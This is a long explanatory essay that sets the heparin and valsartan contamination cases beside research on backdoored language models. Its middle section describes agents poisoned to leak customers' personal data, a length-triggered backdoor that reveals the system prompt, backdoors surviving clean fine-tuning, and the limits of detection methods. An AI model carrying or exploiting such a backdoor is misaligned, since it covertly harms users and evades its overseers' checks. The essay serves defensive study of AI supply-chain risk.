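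An abstract of the CDC study on the website of Saudi Arabia's drug regulator, SFDA, reports that patients often felt sick and short of breath, and that their blood pressure fell within 30 minutes of the injection. It also reports that clinics knew the lot number for only 54 reactions, 52 of which followed a contaminated lot. That share is weaker evidence against OSCS than it seems, because most of the Baxter heparin in those clinics may have contained it. The comparison between facilities is stronger evidence, and so is the absence of further reported cases after the recall, which NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, notes.

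Patients' reactions were an unreliable sign of contamination, and a slightly less toxic adulterant might still be in use. At least ten countries had found OSCS in their heparin by March 2008, but adverse reactions rose only in the United States and Germany. One possible reason is that American doctors tend to inject a large dose quickly, which makes a dangerous fall in blood pressure more likely. Doctors at a Brazilian hospital saw no reactions to heparin that was about 5% OSCS, according to *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs*. Laboratory tests suggested that this OSCS had lost its harmful activity. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* argues that even in the United States, most patients who received contaminated heparin probably had no reaction, since suppliers had likely distributed millions of doses and doctors reported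 only hundreds of cases.

### Identifying an unknown substance

Once clinics reported which lots made people ill, chemists could compare bad heparin with good. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *Sleuths on the Case*, the work began with ten samples from the FDA, six adulterated and four clean. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hid which was which before sending the samples for analysis.

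The main method was nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies its atoms absorb. These frequencies depend on each atom's chemical surroundings, so each structure produces its own set of peaks. One group of atoms gives a peak at 2.06 in heparin and at 2.08 in dermatan sulfate, a common impurity. The bad samples had a peak at 2.16, which neither substance produces. Other peaks showed which sugar the group belonged to and how the sugars were linked. Researchers then made OSCS and confirmed that it matched the contaminant.

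Capillary electrophoresis was a simpler way to screen heparin lots. An electric field pulls the molecules through a very thin tube, separating them by charge and size. OSCS has more sulfate groups than heparin, and therefore more negative charge, so it shows up separately.

The FDA could tell bad lots from good ones about three weeks before it could name the contaminant. In its reply to GAO, the health department conceded that these first methods were imprecise and had probably flagged some good lots. Such mistakes mattered because dialysis patients need heparin. Baxter had wanted a wider recall in early February, but the FDA had it wait until APP Pharmaceuticals, the other large American producer, could supply nearly the whole market.

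Finding a foreign substance in the bad lots didn't prove that it caused the reactions, as the FDA acknowledged on 19 March. Kishimoto, Viswanathan and colleagues (2008), in *Contaminated heparin associated with adverse clinical events*, tested whether it did. In human plasma, OSCS activated an enzyme that leads to the release of bradykinin, which widens blood vessels. When the researchers gave pigs either contaminated heparin or OSCS made in the laboratory, the animals' blood pressure dropped. The laboratory-made OSCS is the important control because it rules out some other impurity in the bad lots as the cause.

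HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System* notes that several of the researchers worked for or advised Momenta Pharmaceuticals. GAO criticised the FDA for accepting help from two unpaid scientists with financial ties to heparin firms without first considering the conflict of interest. The result seems reliable, since other research groups also found OSCS in contaminated lots.

### A test with blank regions

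On 18 June 2008, NMR and capillary electrophoresis became part of the official standard. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) describes this change and two later revisions. In the current NMR test, a technician checks that the chart shows five groups of peaks that belong to heparin, then checks several regions where pure heparin has no peaks. A peak in one of these regions probably means an impurity, even if nobody knows what it is, so the test protects against more than a search for OSCS alone would.

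The 2009 revision replaced electrophoresis with a form of chromatography that can detect 0.1% OSCS, and changed the potency test. Heparin slows clotting by helping a protein called antithrombin block two clotting factors. Laboratories now measure that action with purified ingredients instead of timing a clot, so OSCS no longer adds to the measured potency.

Szajek and colleagues ask whether another contaminant could pass the new tests and answer, "We do not think so." They include staff of the FDA, USP and Baxter, so they are well informed but not neutral. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, a later analysis, gives some reason for caution because it found that the adulterant was not one uniform compound. A test designed around a single form of OSCS might have missed the others, which makes the blank regions more important.

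### Why nobody found the source

Investigators worked backward from Baxter's vials and found OSCS in the active ingredient from Changzhou and in crude heparin that consolidators had delivered there, but they could not trace it any further.

The FDA knew little about the upper tiers. According to GAO, it inspected no Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis. It visited 11 during the crisis and the following 20 months, only two of which it had inspected before. Two consolidators allowed only limited inspections, and one of them refused access to its laboratory and records. The FDA marked both visits "no action indicated" and did not try again. FDA officials told GAO that at least one of the two had not shipped crude heparin directly to the United States, but the agency's import data showed that both had done so in 2006, the year of the earliest known contamination. Pew reports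 that upstream workshops and consolidators also refused access to Baxter's investigators.

Meanwhile China's drug regulator sealed some firms' heparin stocks and told the firms not to open them, so at least one firm could not work out which of its suppliers had delivered OSCS. When FDA inspectors returned about a year later, the firm had finished its tests and permanently dropped two suppliers. A firm that was free to test what it had bought could therefore trace the OSCS back at least one tier.

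A criminal inquiry might have gone further, because police can seize records and question workers. In March 2008 an FDA deputy commissioner, speaking from China, called the authorities there "very cooperative". In June, American officials asked China's Ministry of Public Security to consider a joint investigation. The ministry wanted a referral from the Chinese drug regulator, which declined, saying it had no jurisdiction over exports. Chinese officials also denied that the contamination had happened in China. Their denial is hard to accept, because OSCS was found in crude heparin from Chinese consolidators, and recalls followed within China after the regulator ordered tests of all heparin.

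The paperwork could be wrong even about who had made the active ingredient. One manufacturer had told the FDA in writing that it used no contract firms. The FDA (2009) later wrote to the company that it had not made the heparin it supplied to the United States, and that there was no evidence for its claim that the lots came from Shanghai. The company's American agent had named a plant in Qingdao as an "alternate" site only in June 2008, so anyone relying on the original filing would have gone to the wrong city.

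*Crude Heparin Preparations*, a later chemical analysis, concludes that somebody deliberately added the contaminants in the first steps of production. The presence of OSCS in crude heparin is good evidence that it was added that early. The evidence for intent is also persuasive, since OSCS is man-made and was profitable to add, but it doesn't identify a person or a workshop.

### How many people died

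Published death counts vary widely. NEJM Clinician reports that by April 2008 the CDC had linked 81 deaths to Baxter's vials, and the Brazilian article gives the same number, along with 785 reports of serious reactions. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* puts the toll above 100 in North America alone. *Heparin Mimetics* mentions 246, but that figure counts recorded deaths among patients receiving heparin in the period, many of whom were already gravely ill.

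The FDA, by contrast, could not firmly attribute any individual death to contaminated heparin. Only 13 of the 94 death reports it studied gave the heparin's lot number. The agency could establish for 12 deaths whether the heparin was contaminated, and in seven of those it was not. It judged heparin the probable or likely cause of three deaths, but did not know which lots those patients had received.

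According to GAO's report, the FDA's database has an average of 11 reported deaths a month among heparin patients from February to October 2007. From November 2007 to March 2008 it has 197 in total, about 140 more than expected at the earlier rate. These are raw reports, including duplicates, and publicity probably prompted doctors to report deaths they would otherwise have attributed to illness. But together with the experiments on pigs, the figures make it likely that contaminated heparin killed a considerable number of people. The FDA failed to confirm individual cases mostly because lot numbers were missing and the patients were very sick. The figure of 81 is best read as a count of suspected deaths.

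### What later inspections found

The new tests and import checks greatly reduced the problem. By the end of June 2010, the FDA had collected 141 heparin samples and found OSCS in three, including one from a December 2008 shipment. The agency eventually issued import alerts against more than 30 Chinese firms, according to RAPS's *FDA Warns Chinese Heparin Manufacturer*.

Some firms still tried to get around testing. In November 2016 the FDA sent a warning letter to Dongying Tiandong Pharmaceutical, which had repeatedly retested crude heparin that failed a check for DNA from cattle, sheep and similar animals. BioWorld's *Warning letter shows vulnerabilities of crude heparin used in API* reports that one batch tested at 343 parts per million and later at an acceptable 2.3. A real change of that size in one batch is implausible, so either the batch was badly mixed or one of the measurements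 was wrong. The company had not investigated which.

The next warning, FDA's *Shandong Analysis and Test Center* (2017), was addressed to the director of a laboratory that other firms paid to test for OSCS. *Chinese Heparin Contamination Questions Return With New FDA Warning Letter* (Brennan, 2017) quotes the main findings. The laboratory used NMR, the right method, but did not routinely check that its equipment was fit to detect OSCS. In December 2014 the equipment failed such a check, and the laboratory did not investigate the cause or whether its earlier results were reliable. One analyst said he deleted old data to make room for new. Brennan does not report that the laboratory missed any OSCS. But a drugmaker with a clean result from this laboratory could not know whether the equipment would have detected OSCS, and for some samples the data needed to check may no longer exist.

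## Backdoored base models: what survives a downstream developer's clean training

Like the adulterated heparin, a model with a backdoor passes tests of normal function. A developer who builds on such a model usually trains it further on clean data, but in experiments from 2025 and 2026, this often failed to remove the backdoor.

### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

An ordinary flaw appears at some rate in normal use. If a model gives the wrong dose in 1% of its answers about medicines, a test with 1,000 questions about medicines will almost certainly reveal the flaw. A backdoor activates only when the input contains its trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one of every ten million requests, a benchmark of 1,000 questions has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing it. Without the trigger, the model's score will look normal.

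Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, measured this on agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a customer database or a web browser. The released version of Qwen 2.5 7B completed 22.6% of a set of customer-service tasks for an online shop. Fine-tuning on clean examples raised this to 41.7%, and fine-tuning on heavily poisoned examples raised it to 39.1%. The poisoned agent also sent the customer's personal details to an outside server every time the trigger appeared. A developer who compared only its completion rate with the original Qwen's would have seen a large improvement.

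When less of the data was poisoned, the agent completed 35.4% of the tasks, which Boisvert and colleagues still treat as matching the clean version. The six-point gap could be chance, and a buyer couldn't measure it without a clean version of the same model.

### Fine-tuning a compromised model on clean data

To simulate a developer who unknowingly downloads a compromised model, Boisvert and colleagues then took agents that already had the backdoor and trained them only on clean data.

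In the customer-service tests, the attacker had used shop tasks to plant the backdoor, and the developer wanted an airline agent. The developer's clean data was 70 airline examples plus 930, 1,930 or 4,930 general examples of tool use. In the web-browsing tests, the developer had better data, a clean version of the dataset that the attacker had poisoned. Attack success is the share of tests containing the trigger in which the agent leaked the data.

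| Tasks | Model | Clean training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1,000–5,000 examples, all weights | 98% | above 90% |
| Airline service | Qwen 2.5 7B | 500 or 1,000 examples, adapter only | 98% | 100% |
| Airline service | Qwen 2.5 3B | 1,000–5,000 examples, all weights | 55% | above 90% |
| Web browsing | 7–8 billion weights | clean version of the original data | 100% | 100% |
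| Shop service | Qwen 2.5 7B | reinforcement learning on 200 tasks | 99.7% | 99.6% |

The paper's appendix reports 55% attack success for the smallest model before clean training, but the main text says attack success "remains above 90%" afterwards. If both are right, clean training made the backdoor more reliable. This is odd but possible, because the trigger was in the customer's record, and an agent that has learned to use its tools properly is more likely to open that record.

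An adapter can override the frozen base weights' behavior, but the clean examples didn't contain the trigger, so nothing in them taught the adapter to suppress the leak. The reinforcement learning result probably has a similar explanation. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and an agent can finish a task while leaking the customer's address. The 200 training tasks never contained the trigger either, so the leak was never rewarded or penalized. The agent did learn from the training, as its task completion rate rose from 35% to 45%.

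The airline experiments were a mild test in one respect. When training could change all the weights, the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves them, was a tenth of the rate the researchers had used to plant the backdoor. The web experiments used the full rate and attack success was still 100%, so mild training can't fully explain why the backdoor survived.

The compromised base models were also heavily poisoned, at rates of 50% for customer service and 25% for the web. Those rates are realistic for an attacker who publishes his own model and controls its training. The results are weaker evidence about backdoors introduced through a few bad documents.

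### What makes a backdoor fade

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result. The trigger is the length of the input, not a special word or phrase. When the input exceeds a threshold length, the model prints its system prompt, which may contain instructions a company wants to keep secret. Before any further training, the attack worked every time on inputs slightly longer than the threshold.

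The researchers then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news stories by topic, and attack success fell to about 40%. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a developer who checked only the accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

A success rate of 40% is still useful to an attacker who can try again. Five independent attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵).

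The backdoor probably faded more here because ordinary data can contain a length trigger. Some news stories are long enough to meet the condition, and each taught the model to answer normally at that length. A clean customer-service dataset, by contrast, will almost never contain an attacker's chosen phrase. Wen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but another of their experiments supports it. They added 100 correctly answered examples of triggering length to the poisoned training data. For a trigger tied to one exact length, attack success fell from 97% to 78%. For a trigger that covered every length above a threshold, it was still 95%.

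Persistence also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted the same backdoor using three mixtures of clean and poisoned text, then continued training on clean text alone. All three versions worked almost perfectly at the start, then weakened slowly at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers decline to say what makes a backdoor last. They also cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

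A developer who suspects a backdoor cannot rely on the usual safety training to remove it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that Hubinger's group found that adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made backdoors harder to detect. More specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input, improved removal even when nobody knew the trigger.

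### After the first tier

Boisvert and colleagues tested one downstream tier, as did Wen and colleagues. Neither study tested a merge or a quantised copy, which follow the first fine-tune in the invented chain from Alder to FrontDesk. If each tier kept 40% of the attack's success, three tiers would leave 6.4% (0.4³); at 99% each, they would leave 97%. The experiments don't show whether losses compound in this way.

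Whether a backdoor survives a merge depends partly on where it was introduced. An equal merge of Alder-Clinic and Alder-Chat halves the changes from each fine-tuning, so a backdoor from Alder-Clinic's training data may weaken. A backdoor in Alder itself is more likely to survive because both parents have it, so merging two of its fine-tunes probably offers little protection.

Quantisation probably offers little protection either, since rounding changes the weights so slightly. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors by training adapters on models held at four-bit and eight-bit precision, so low precision doesn't prevent a backdoor from working. However, quantising a model after it has been compromised is a slightly different case.

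### How few documents it takes

Developers train base models on text from the public web, where almost anybody can post, so an attacker can get a backdoor into a model without publishing one. Earlier research assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

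Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents teaching the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the training data of the 13-billion-weight models.

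Pooling heparin dilutes an adulterant, but adding clean text did not dilute the backdoor in the same way.

Fine-tuning results mostly fit a fixed number of poisoned examples better than a fixed percentage. On the shop tasks, with 4,000 clean examples, Boisvert and colleagues found that 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On the web tasks, with about 45,000 examples, the smallest number that had any effect was 225. The web dataset was about 11 times as large, but the attack needed only about three times as many poisoned examples to have any effect, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and triggers also differed. Wen and colleagues needed about 90 poisoned examples for an average success rate of 91%.

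None of these experiments trained a model from scratch, so they do not test the figure of 250. Souly and colleagues used a harmless, easily measured backdoor and did not check whether it would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Their result shows that a few documents can get a backdoor into a base model, but not that it would still be there in a product.

Screening the data beforehand is difficult. Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned training examples through four guardrail models built to flag harmful content. The best one caught less than 8%, and it also flagged 52% of the harmless customer-service examples because they contained addresses and card numbers. Each step of a leak can look like normal work for an agent that handles personal data.

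### Comparing a model with a trusted ancestor

When the base model is known and trustworthy, an auditor can look for behaviour that appeared after it. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tested this on models that insert an attacker's content whenever they do a certain kind of task. The task itself is the trigger, so there is no special phrase to find. One of these models mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the short verses it wrote.

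The method uses only the two models' outputs, including the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The auditor first gives both models the same prompts from 141 kinds of task and picks the three tasks on which their predictions differ most. The auditor then collects 90 answers per task from each model and searches for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the derived model's answers and in none of the base model's. "Guatemala" meets both conditions, so the auditor reports the model as poisoned.

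Sun and colleagues tested 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The method flagged the model and named the right task in 56 cases, but the poisoning had hardly worked in about half of the models. Among the 53 in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, the detection rate was 85% (45 of 53). The method also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model's training had taught it to write "make sure" in its summaries.

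Comparing a suspect model with its base model keeps false alarms down. When the researchers specified which task to examine but removed this comparison, the method flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also 28 of the 30 clean ones. Like the heparin test that looks for peaks where pure heparin has none, the method doesn't require the tester to know what was added. Both can also miss an addition that resembles the reference. For example, the method missed an attack that made the model write about birds, because the base model also wrote about birds.

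The auditor has to guess in advance which tasks might be poisoned. When Sun and colleagues took the poisoned task off the list of 141, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. Training on more harmless tasks also made the poisoning harder to detect. With 100 harmless tasks instead of 20, the method found the poisoned task in at most two of 12 models, down from eight, though a longer shortlist brought the number back to eight.

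Comparing two models can't reveal a backdoor they share. If Alder has a backdoor and the auditor compares Alder-Clinic with Alder, both will respond to the trigger and the difference will be close to zero. The auditor would need an ancestor that predates the backdoor, and a base model may not have one. For later tiers, the auditor could compare each model with its parent to find where the behaviour first appears. Stored samples would have let a heparin refinery test one consolidator at a time in much the same way. This method requires a correct record of each model's parents. An auditor who trusted Rio's launch card would have compared it with Qwen alone, and might have blamed IplanRio for a fault that came from Nex-N2-Pro.

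Detectors that compare weights instead of answers can also fail. Boisvert and colleagues tested one called Watch the Weights, which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights and flags inputs that activate those directions unusually. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of the harmless web tasks, which makes it useless in that form. Its baseline for normal inputs came from data that differed somewhat from the real tasks, so it flagged nearly everything as unusual.

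### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs neither the ancestor model nor knowledge of the trigger. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned training examples more strongly than clean ones. Given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, such a model often produces text resembling its poisoned training data, including the trigger.

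The scanner collects 510 outputs of this kind and finds the strings that recur in them. It then puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a real trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its range of possible answers narrows, and those answers differ sharply from its normal ones. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

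*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produces one fixed output. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that write insecure code when triggered, which is harder because the output varies.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer of FrontDesk could not use it. Microsoft tested it only on models of up to 14 billion weights, and it works best when the backdoor has a fixed output. Microsoft advises using it alongside other defences. The scanner can't repair a model, and AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the main option after a positive result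 is to discard the model.

Later work suggests that the scanner would miss some kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a model whose trigger was a way of talking about Harry Potter rather than a fixed string. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote freely had anything to do with the backdoor. Sun and colleagues point out that methods for reconstructing a trigger phrase don't directly apply when the task itself is the trigger. Wen and colleagues tried BAIT, a different scanner that looks for suspicious outputs, on their length-triggered models, and it found nothing. They note that a tester who thought to check length could send similar texts of different lengths and look for a sudden change.

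Even a scanner with a good detection rate would produce many false alarms on a site the size of the Hub. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner has the rates that Sun and colleagues measured, finding 85% of working attacks and wrongly flagging one clean model in 30. Scanning 1,000 models would produce about 33 false alarms and probably one true one. Somebody would have to investigate every flagged model, so it makes sense to start with those that have the most descendants.

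### Monitoring internal activity

An auditor with the weights can also examine the network's internal activity as it runs, usually with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns that activity into a score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues built them without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The AUROC was over 99%, meaning that a probe would score a random triggered input higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time.

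This is impressive, but a probe can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a product in use than to scanning a model before release. The AUROC also doesn't give the number of false alarms. If a probe wrongly flagged one request in 1,000, a service with a million requests a day would have 1,000 false alarms daily.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined where the trigger is processed in models with one and eight billion weights that switch from English to French or German when triggered. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Removing the part of a network that recognises the trigger may therefore not disable the backdoor. Sun and colleagues tried using internal signals to find the poisoned task, but these worked no better than comparing outputs.

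### No injured patients to count

Adulterated heparin was discovered because it made people ill, and clinics' reports showed chemists which lots to compare. A backdoor prompts no such reports until somebody uses the trigger, and perhaps not even then. In one of the shop conversations that Boisvert and colleagues reproduce, the agent sends the customer's address to an outside server and then changes her order as she asked, so she has no reason to complain.

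A backdoor triggered by conversation length might leave more evidence, because ordinary users would set it off accidentally. Wen and colleagues simulated a backdoor that tries to email the conversation to an attacker. It leaked the conversation correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of those longer than 700. A company that logged its agent's outgoing emails could notice the pattern, though its customers probably wouldn't.

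There appears to be no public record of a backdoor planted in the weights of a deployed product. Researchers planted all the backdoors described here. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) lists real supply-chain incidents, all of them in software, such as a compromised component of the PyTorch toolkit that let attackers steal login keys. The lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that product weights are clean, since few people have looked and the available tests miss some kinds of backdoor. Attackers may also have had no need to tamper with weights, because malicious code gives them control of a computer immediately.

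Hidden behaviour can also come from the software around a model. Arif and colleagues changed the output of fifteen AI systems by altering only the wrapper (the code that prepares prompts and formats answers) and its settings file. The weights stayed the same, so comparing or scanning them would not have revealed the change. If FrontDesk misbehaved only when a certain phrase appeared, an investigator would have to run the model without the company's wrapper before blaming Alder or anyone else upstream.

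## Valsartan, 2018: a process change that put a carcinogen into many brands

The carcinogen in valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure and heart failure, got there by accident, unlike a planted backdoor or the heparin adulterant, which was added for profit. A Chinese manufacturer, Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, changed how it made the active ingredient, and the new process also produced a little N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). According to *Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan*, NDMA is a probable human carcinogen that researchers use to give rats cancer in trials of anti-cancer drugs. Huahai sold the contaminated ingredient for about six years, and other companies made it into tablets that they sold under their own names.

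### How the new process made NDMA

The valsartan molecule contains a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom. Manufacturers build this ring with azide, a reactive nitrogen compound. Because azide can damage DNA, they destroy the leftover azide with sodium nitrite and acid.

In November 2011 Huahai approved a version of the process that used a new solvent. FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), a warning letter to the company, reports that Huahai wanted a higher yield and lower costs. The published letter blacks out the solvent's name, but EMA's *Assessment report* (2019), from the European Medicines Agency, describes how NDMA forms from the solvent dimethylformamide. Some of the solvent breaks down, especially when hot:

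dimethylformamide + water → dimethylamine + formic acid.

The sodium nitrite and acid form nitrous acid, which destroys the azide but also reacts with the dimethylamine:

dimethylamine + nitrous acid → NDMA + water.

The solvent and the nitrite each had a proper use. The carcinogen, NDMA, formed only when Huahai combined them, so both could have arrived free of it, and every raw material could have come with an accurate certificate of analysis.

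Huahai later gave EMA results for 6,833 batches. The batches contained 60 parts per million (ppm) of NDMA on average and 240 ppm at most. The average was about 200 times the 0.3 ppm limit that regulators set after the discovery.

### Why the purity tests did not catch it

Drug makers choose their impurity tests based on what a process might produce. Gottlieb and Woodcock, who then headed the FDA and its drug centre, explain in *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation* that nobody had expected NDMA from this process, so nobody tested for it. An inspector who read the company's test records would have found nothing about NDMA.

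General limits on impurities were far too loose to catch NDMA. EMA mentions a valsartan maker that allowed up to 0.10%, or 1,000 ppm, of a different by-product. Even Huahai's worst batch contained less than a quarter as much NDMA.

Huahai had some warning. When it tested batches from the new process in 2012, the charts showed at least one unexplained peak where NDMA would be expected to appear. The company told inspectors it had noticed a peak in that region during valsartan testing and taken it for noise. Nobody has shown that these peaks were NDMA, but under the current heparin test, an unexplained peak in a blank region would count as a probable impurity.

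*FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018) reports that FDA inspectors had also criticised the company before the recall, in November 2016 and May 2017. In 2017 they found that it had not properly investigated unidentified impurities. According to FDA's *Q&A on angiotensin II receptor blocker (ARB) medication class investigation*, that criticism concerned tests that would not normally detect NDMA. The warning letter describes a similar lapse with another ingredient. After a customer complained in 2016 that two batches exceeded the limit for a probable carcinogen, Huahai took them back, reprocessed them and sold them outside the United States.

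The FDA rejected Huahai's argument that predicting NDMA would have required "an extra dimension over current industry practice". The company has a point, since Gottlieb and Woodcock had written that neither regulators nor industry fully understood how NDMA could form in this process, and the FDA also reviews manufacturing changes. But chemists had known for decades that amines and nitrite can form nitrosamines, the class of compounds that includes NDMA, and a chemist who had listed the solvent's breakdown products would have found an amine. The unexplained peaks further weaken the company's defence.

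### Who noticed first

EMA announced in July 2018 that Huahai had detected the impurity. Press reports disagreed about this, as PharmTech (2018) noted that September. The FDA's warning letter is more exact. It says that a customer complained on 6 June 2018 of an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvent, and the peak turned out to be NDMA. Huahai may well have identified the substance, but only after the customer complained.

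On 19 June, Prinston Pharmaceuticals, an American company that made tablets from Huahai's valsartan, told the FDA that it had stopped production. This was about six and a half years after Huahai approved the new process.

### Following the ingredient into tablets

Companies that sell medicines have to tell regulators who makes the active ingredient, so the FDA could search its own files for Huahai's customers. It identified four companies that used Huahai's valsartan in products for the American market. It also found 13 other makers of the ingredient, which supplied more than 20 companies. The first American recalls came on 13 July, 24 days after Prinston's report. Alder's laboratory has only a download counter, so it could not even list the companies that use what it released.

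Other countries acted at about the same time. On 6 July Japan's health ministry announced the contamination, and ASKA Pharmaceutical recalled tablets made with Huahai's ingredient, according to *Rapid and efficient high-performance liquid chromatography analysis of N-nitrosodimethylamine impurity in valsartan*. Medical Dialogues' *EU investigating second impurity in Valsartan* reports recalls in more than 50 countries. According to *Hypertension trials update*, recalls in Germany of valsartan from Huahai and a second Chinese maker affected about 40% of patients on the drug. By the end of August companies were recalling more than half of all valsartan products in the United States.

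The FDA's early list made the tracing look more complete than it was. On 20 August the FDA announced it had "recently learned" that Torrent Pharmaceuticals used the affected ingredient. Torrent was probably the fourth company on the list, the one that had needed further investigation, but its tablets stayed on sale for five weeks after the first recalls.

Repackagers, which buy tablets and sell them under another name, were harder to trace. On 24 July the FDA published a list of valsartan products that the recall did not affect. Three days later it had to remove five repackagers from that list, and it found a sixth that had been on neither list. Some repackagers sold both affected and unaffected valsartan, so the company's name alone was not enough to tell whether a bottle was safe.

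Patients also needed the lot number, which pharmacy bottles often lacked. FDA's *Statement on the agency's ongoing efforts to resolve safety issue* acknowledges that many patients and pharmacists could not tell whether a medicine had been recalled. Some probably returned uncontaminated tablets to be safe. The agency knew how many people took this class of drugs but not how many had taken a contaminated one.

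### The same reaction in other factories

Tracing Huahai's ingredient forward could not have found all the contaminated tablets, because other manufacturers had made the same mistake independently. Hetero Labs in India used a similar process, and its valsartan also contained NDMA. Other amines gave related carcinogens, including N-nitrosodiethylamine (NDEA) and one known as NMBA. Valsartan belongs to a family of drugs called sartans, several of which contain the same nitrogen ring, so the problem extended to them too. The FDA's log shows how the American recalls spread:

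| First recall | Drug | Maker of the ingredient | Carcinogen | Sold by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | valsartan | Zhejiang Huahai | NDMA | Prinston, Teva |
| August 2018 | valsartan | Hetero | NDMA | Camber |
| August 2018 | valsartan | Zhejiang Huahai | NDMA | Torrent |
| October 2018 | irbesartan | Aurobindo | NDEA | ScieGen |
| November 2018 | losartan | Zhejiang Huahai | NDEA | Sandoz |
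| November 2018 | valsartan | Mylan | NDEA | Mylan, Teva |
| December 2018 | losartan | Hetero | NDEA, later NMBA | Torrent, later Camber and others |

Regulators found these products by searching for a risky process instead of a particular supplier. Finding flaws in AI models may require the same kind of search. If two laboratories train unrelated models with the same faulty method, both models could have the same flaw, and no comparison of their weights would connect them.

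Reused solvents also spread the contamination. The Indian company Lantech cleaned used solvent for makers of valsartan, and FDA inspectors found NDEA in its recovered solvent. A factory could therefore contaminate its product even if its own process could not form a nitrosamine. EMA notes that regulators did not generally assess solvent recovery, because it was not part of the manufacturing process that companies declared. In *FDA Statement on the agency's list of known nitrosamine-free valsartan*, Gottlieb told drug makers to find out whether their materials were recycled, even if the supplier had not disclosed it. Similarly, a model trained on another model's text can pick up a trait from it, even if nobody has declared that the text was used.

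### How dangerous the tablets were

EMA estimated the cancer risk from experiments on rats. A daily dose of 0.096 milligrams of NDMA per kilogram of body weight causes tumours in half of the rats. EMA assumed that risk rises in proportion to dose. Half is 50,000 in 100,000, so a risk of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a dose 50,000 times smaller, or 96 nanograms a day for a person weighing 50 kg. Over 70 years, that adds up to 2,453 micrograms.

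The most contaminated brand had an average of 24.1 micrograms in its strongest tablet. Somebody who took one every day from July 2012 to July 2018 would have swallowed

24.1 × 2,190 days ≈ 52,800 micrograms,

which is 21.5 times the lifetime amount. The estimated risk is therefore 21.5 in 100,000, or about 1 in 5,000. A second method, which EMA considers more realistic, gave between 9.6 and 14 in 100,000. Adding four years of exposure to NDEA raised the first estimate to 29.5.

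The FDA estimated 1 in 8,000. It assumed four years of exposure instead of six, which explains most of the difference, since EMA's method gives about 1 in 7,000 for four years. Both are worst-case estimates. Most patients took lower doses, and few can have received an affected brand with every prescription.

The highest NDMA level the FDA reported was 20.19 micrograms in a tablet, according to *Estimated Cancer Risks Associated with Nitrosamine Contamination in Commonly Used Medications*. That is about as much as in 60 pounds of bacon, by the FDA's figures for food.

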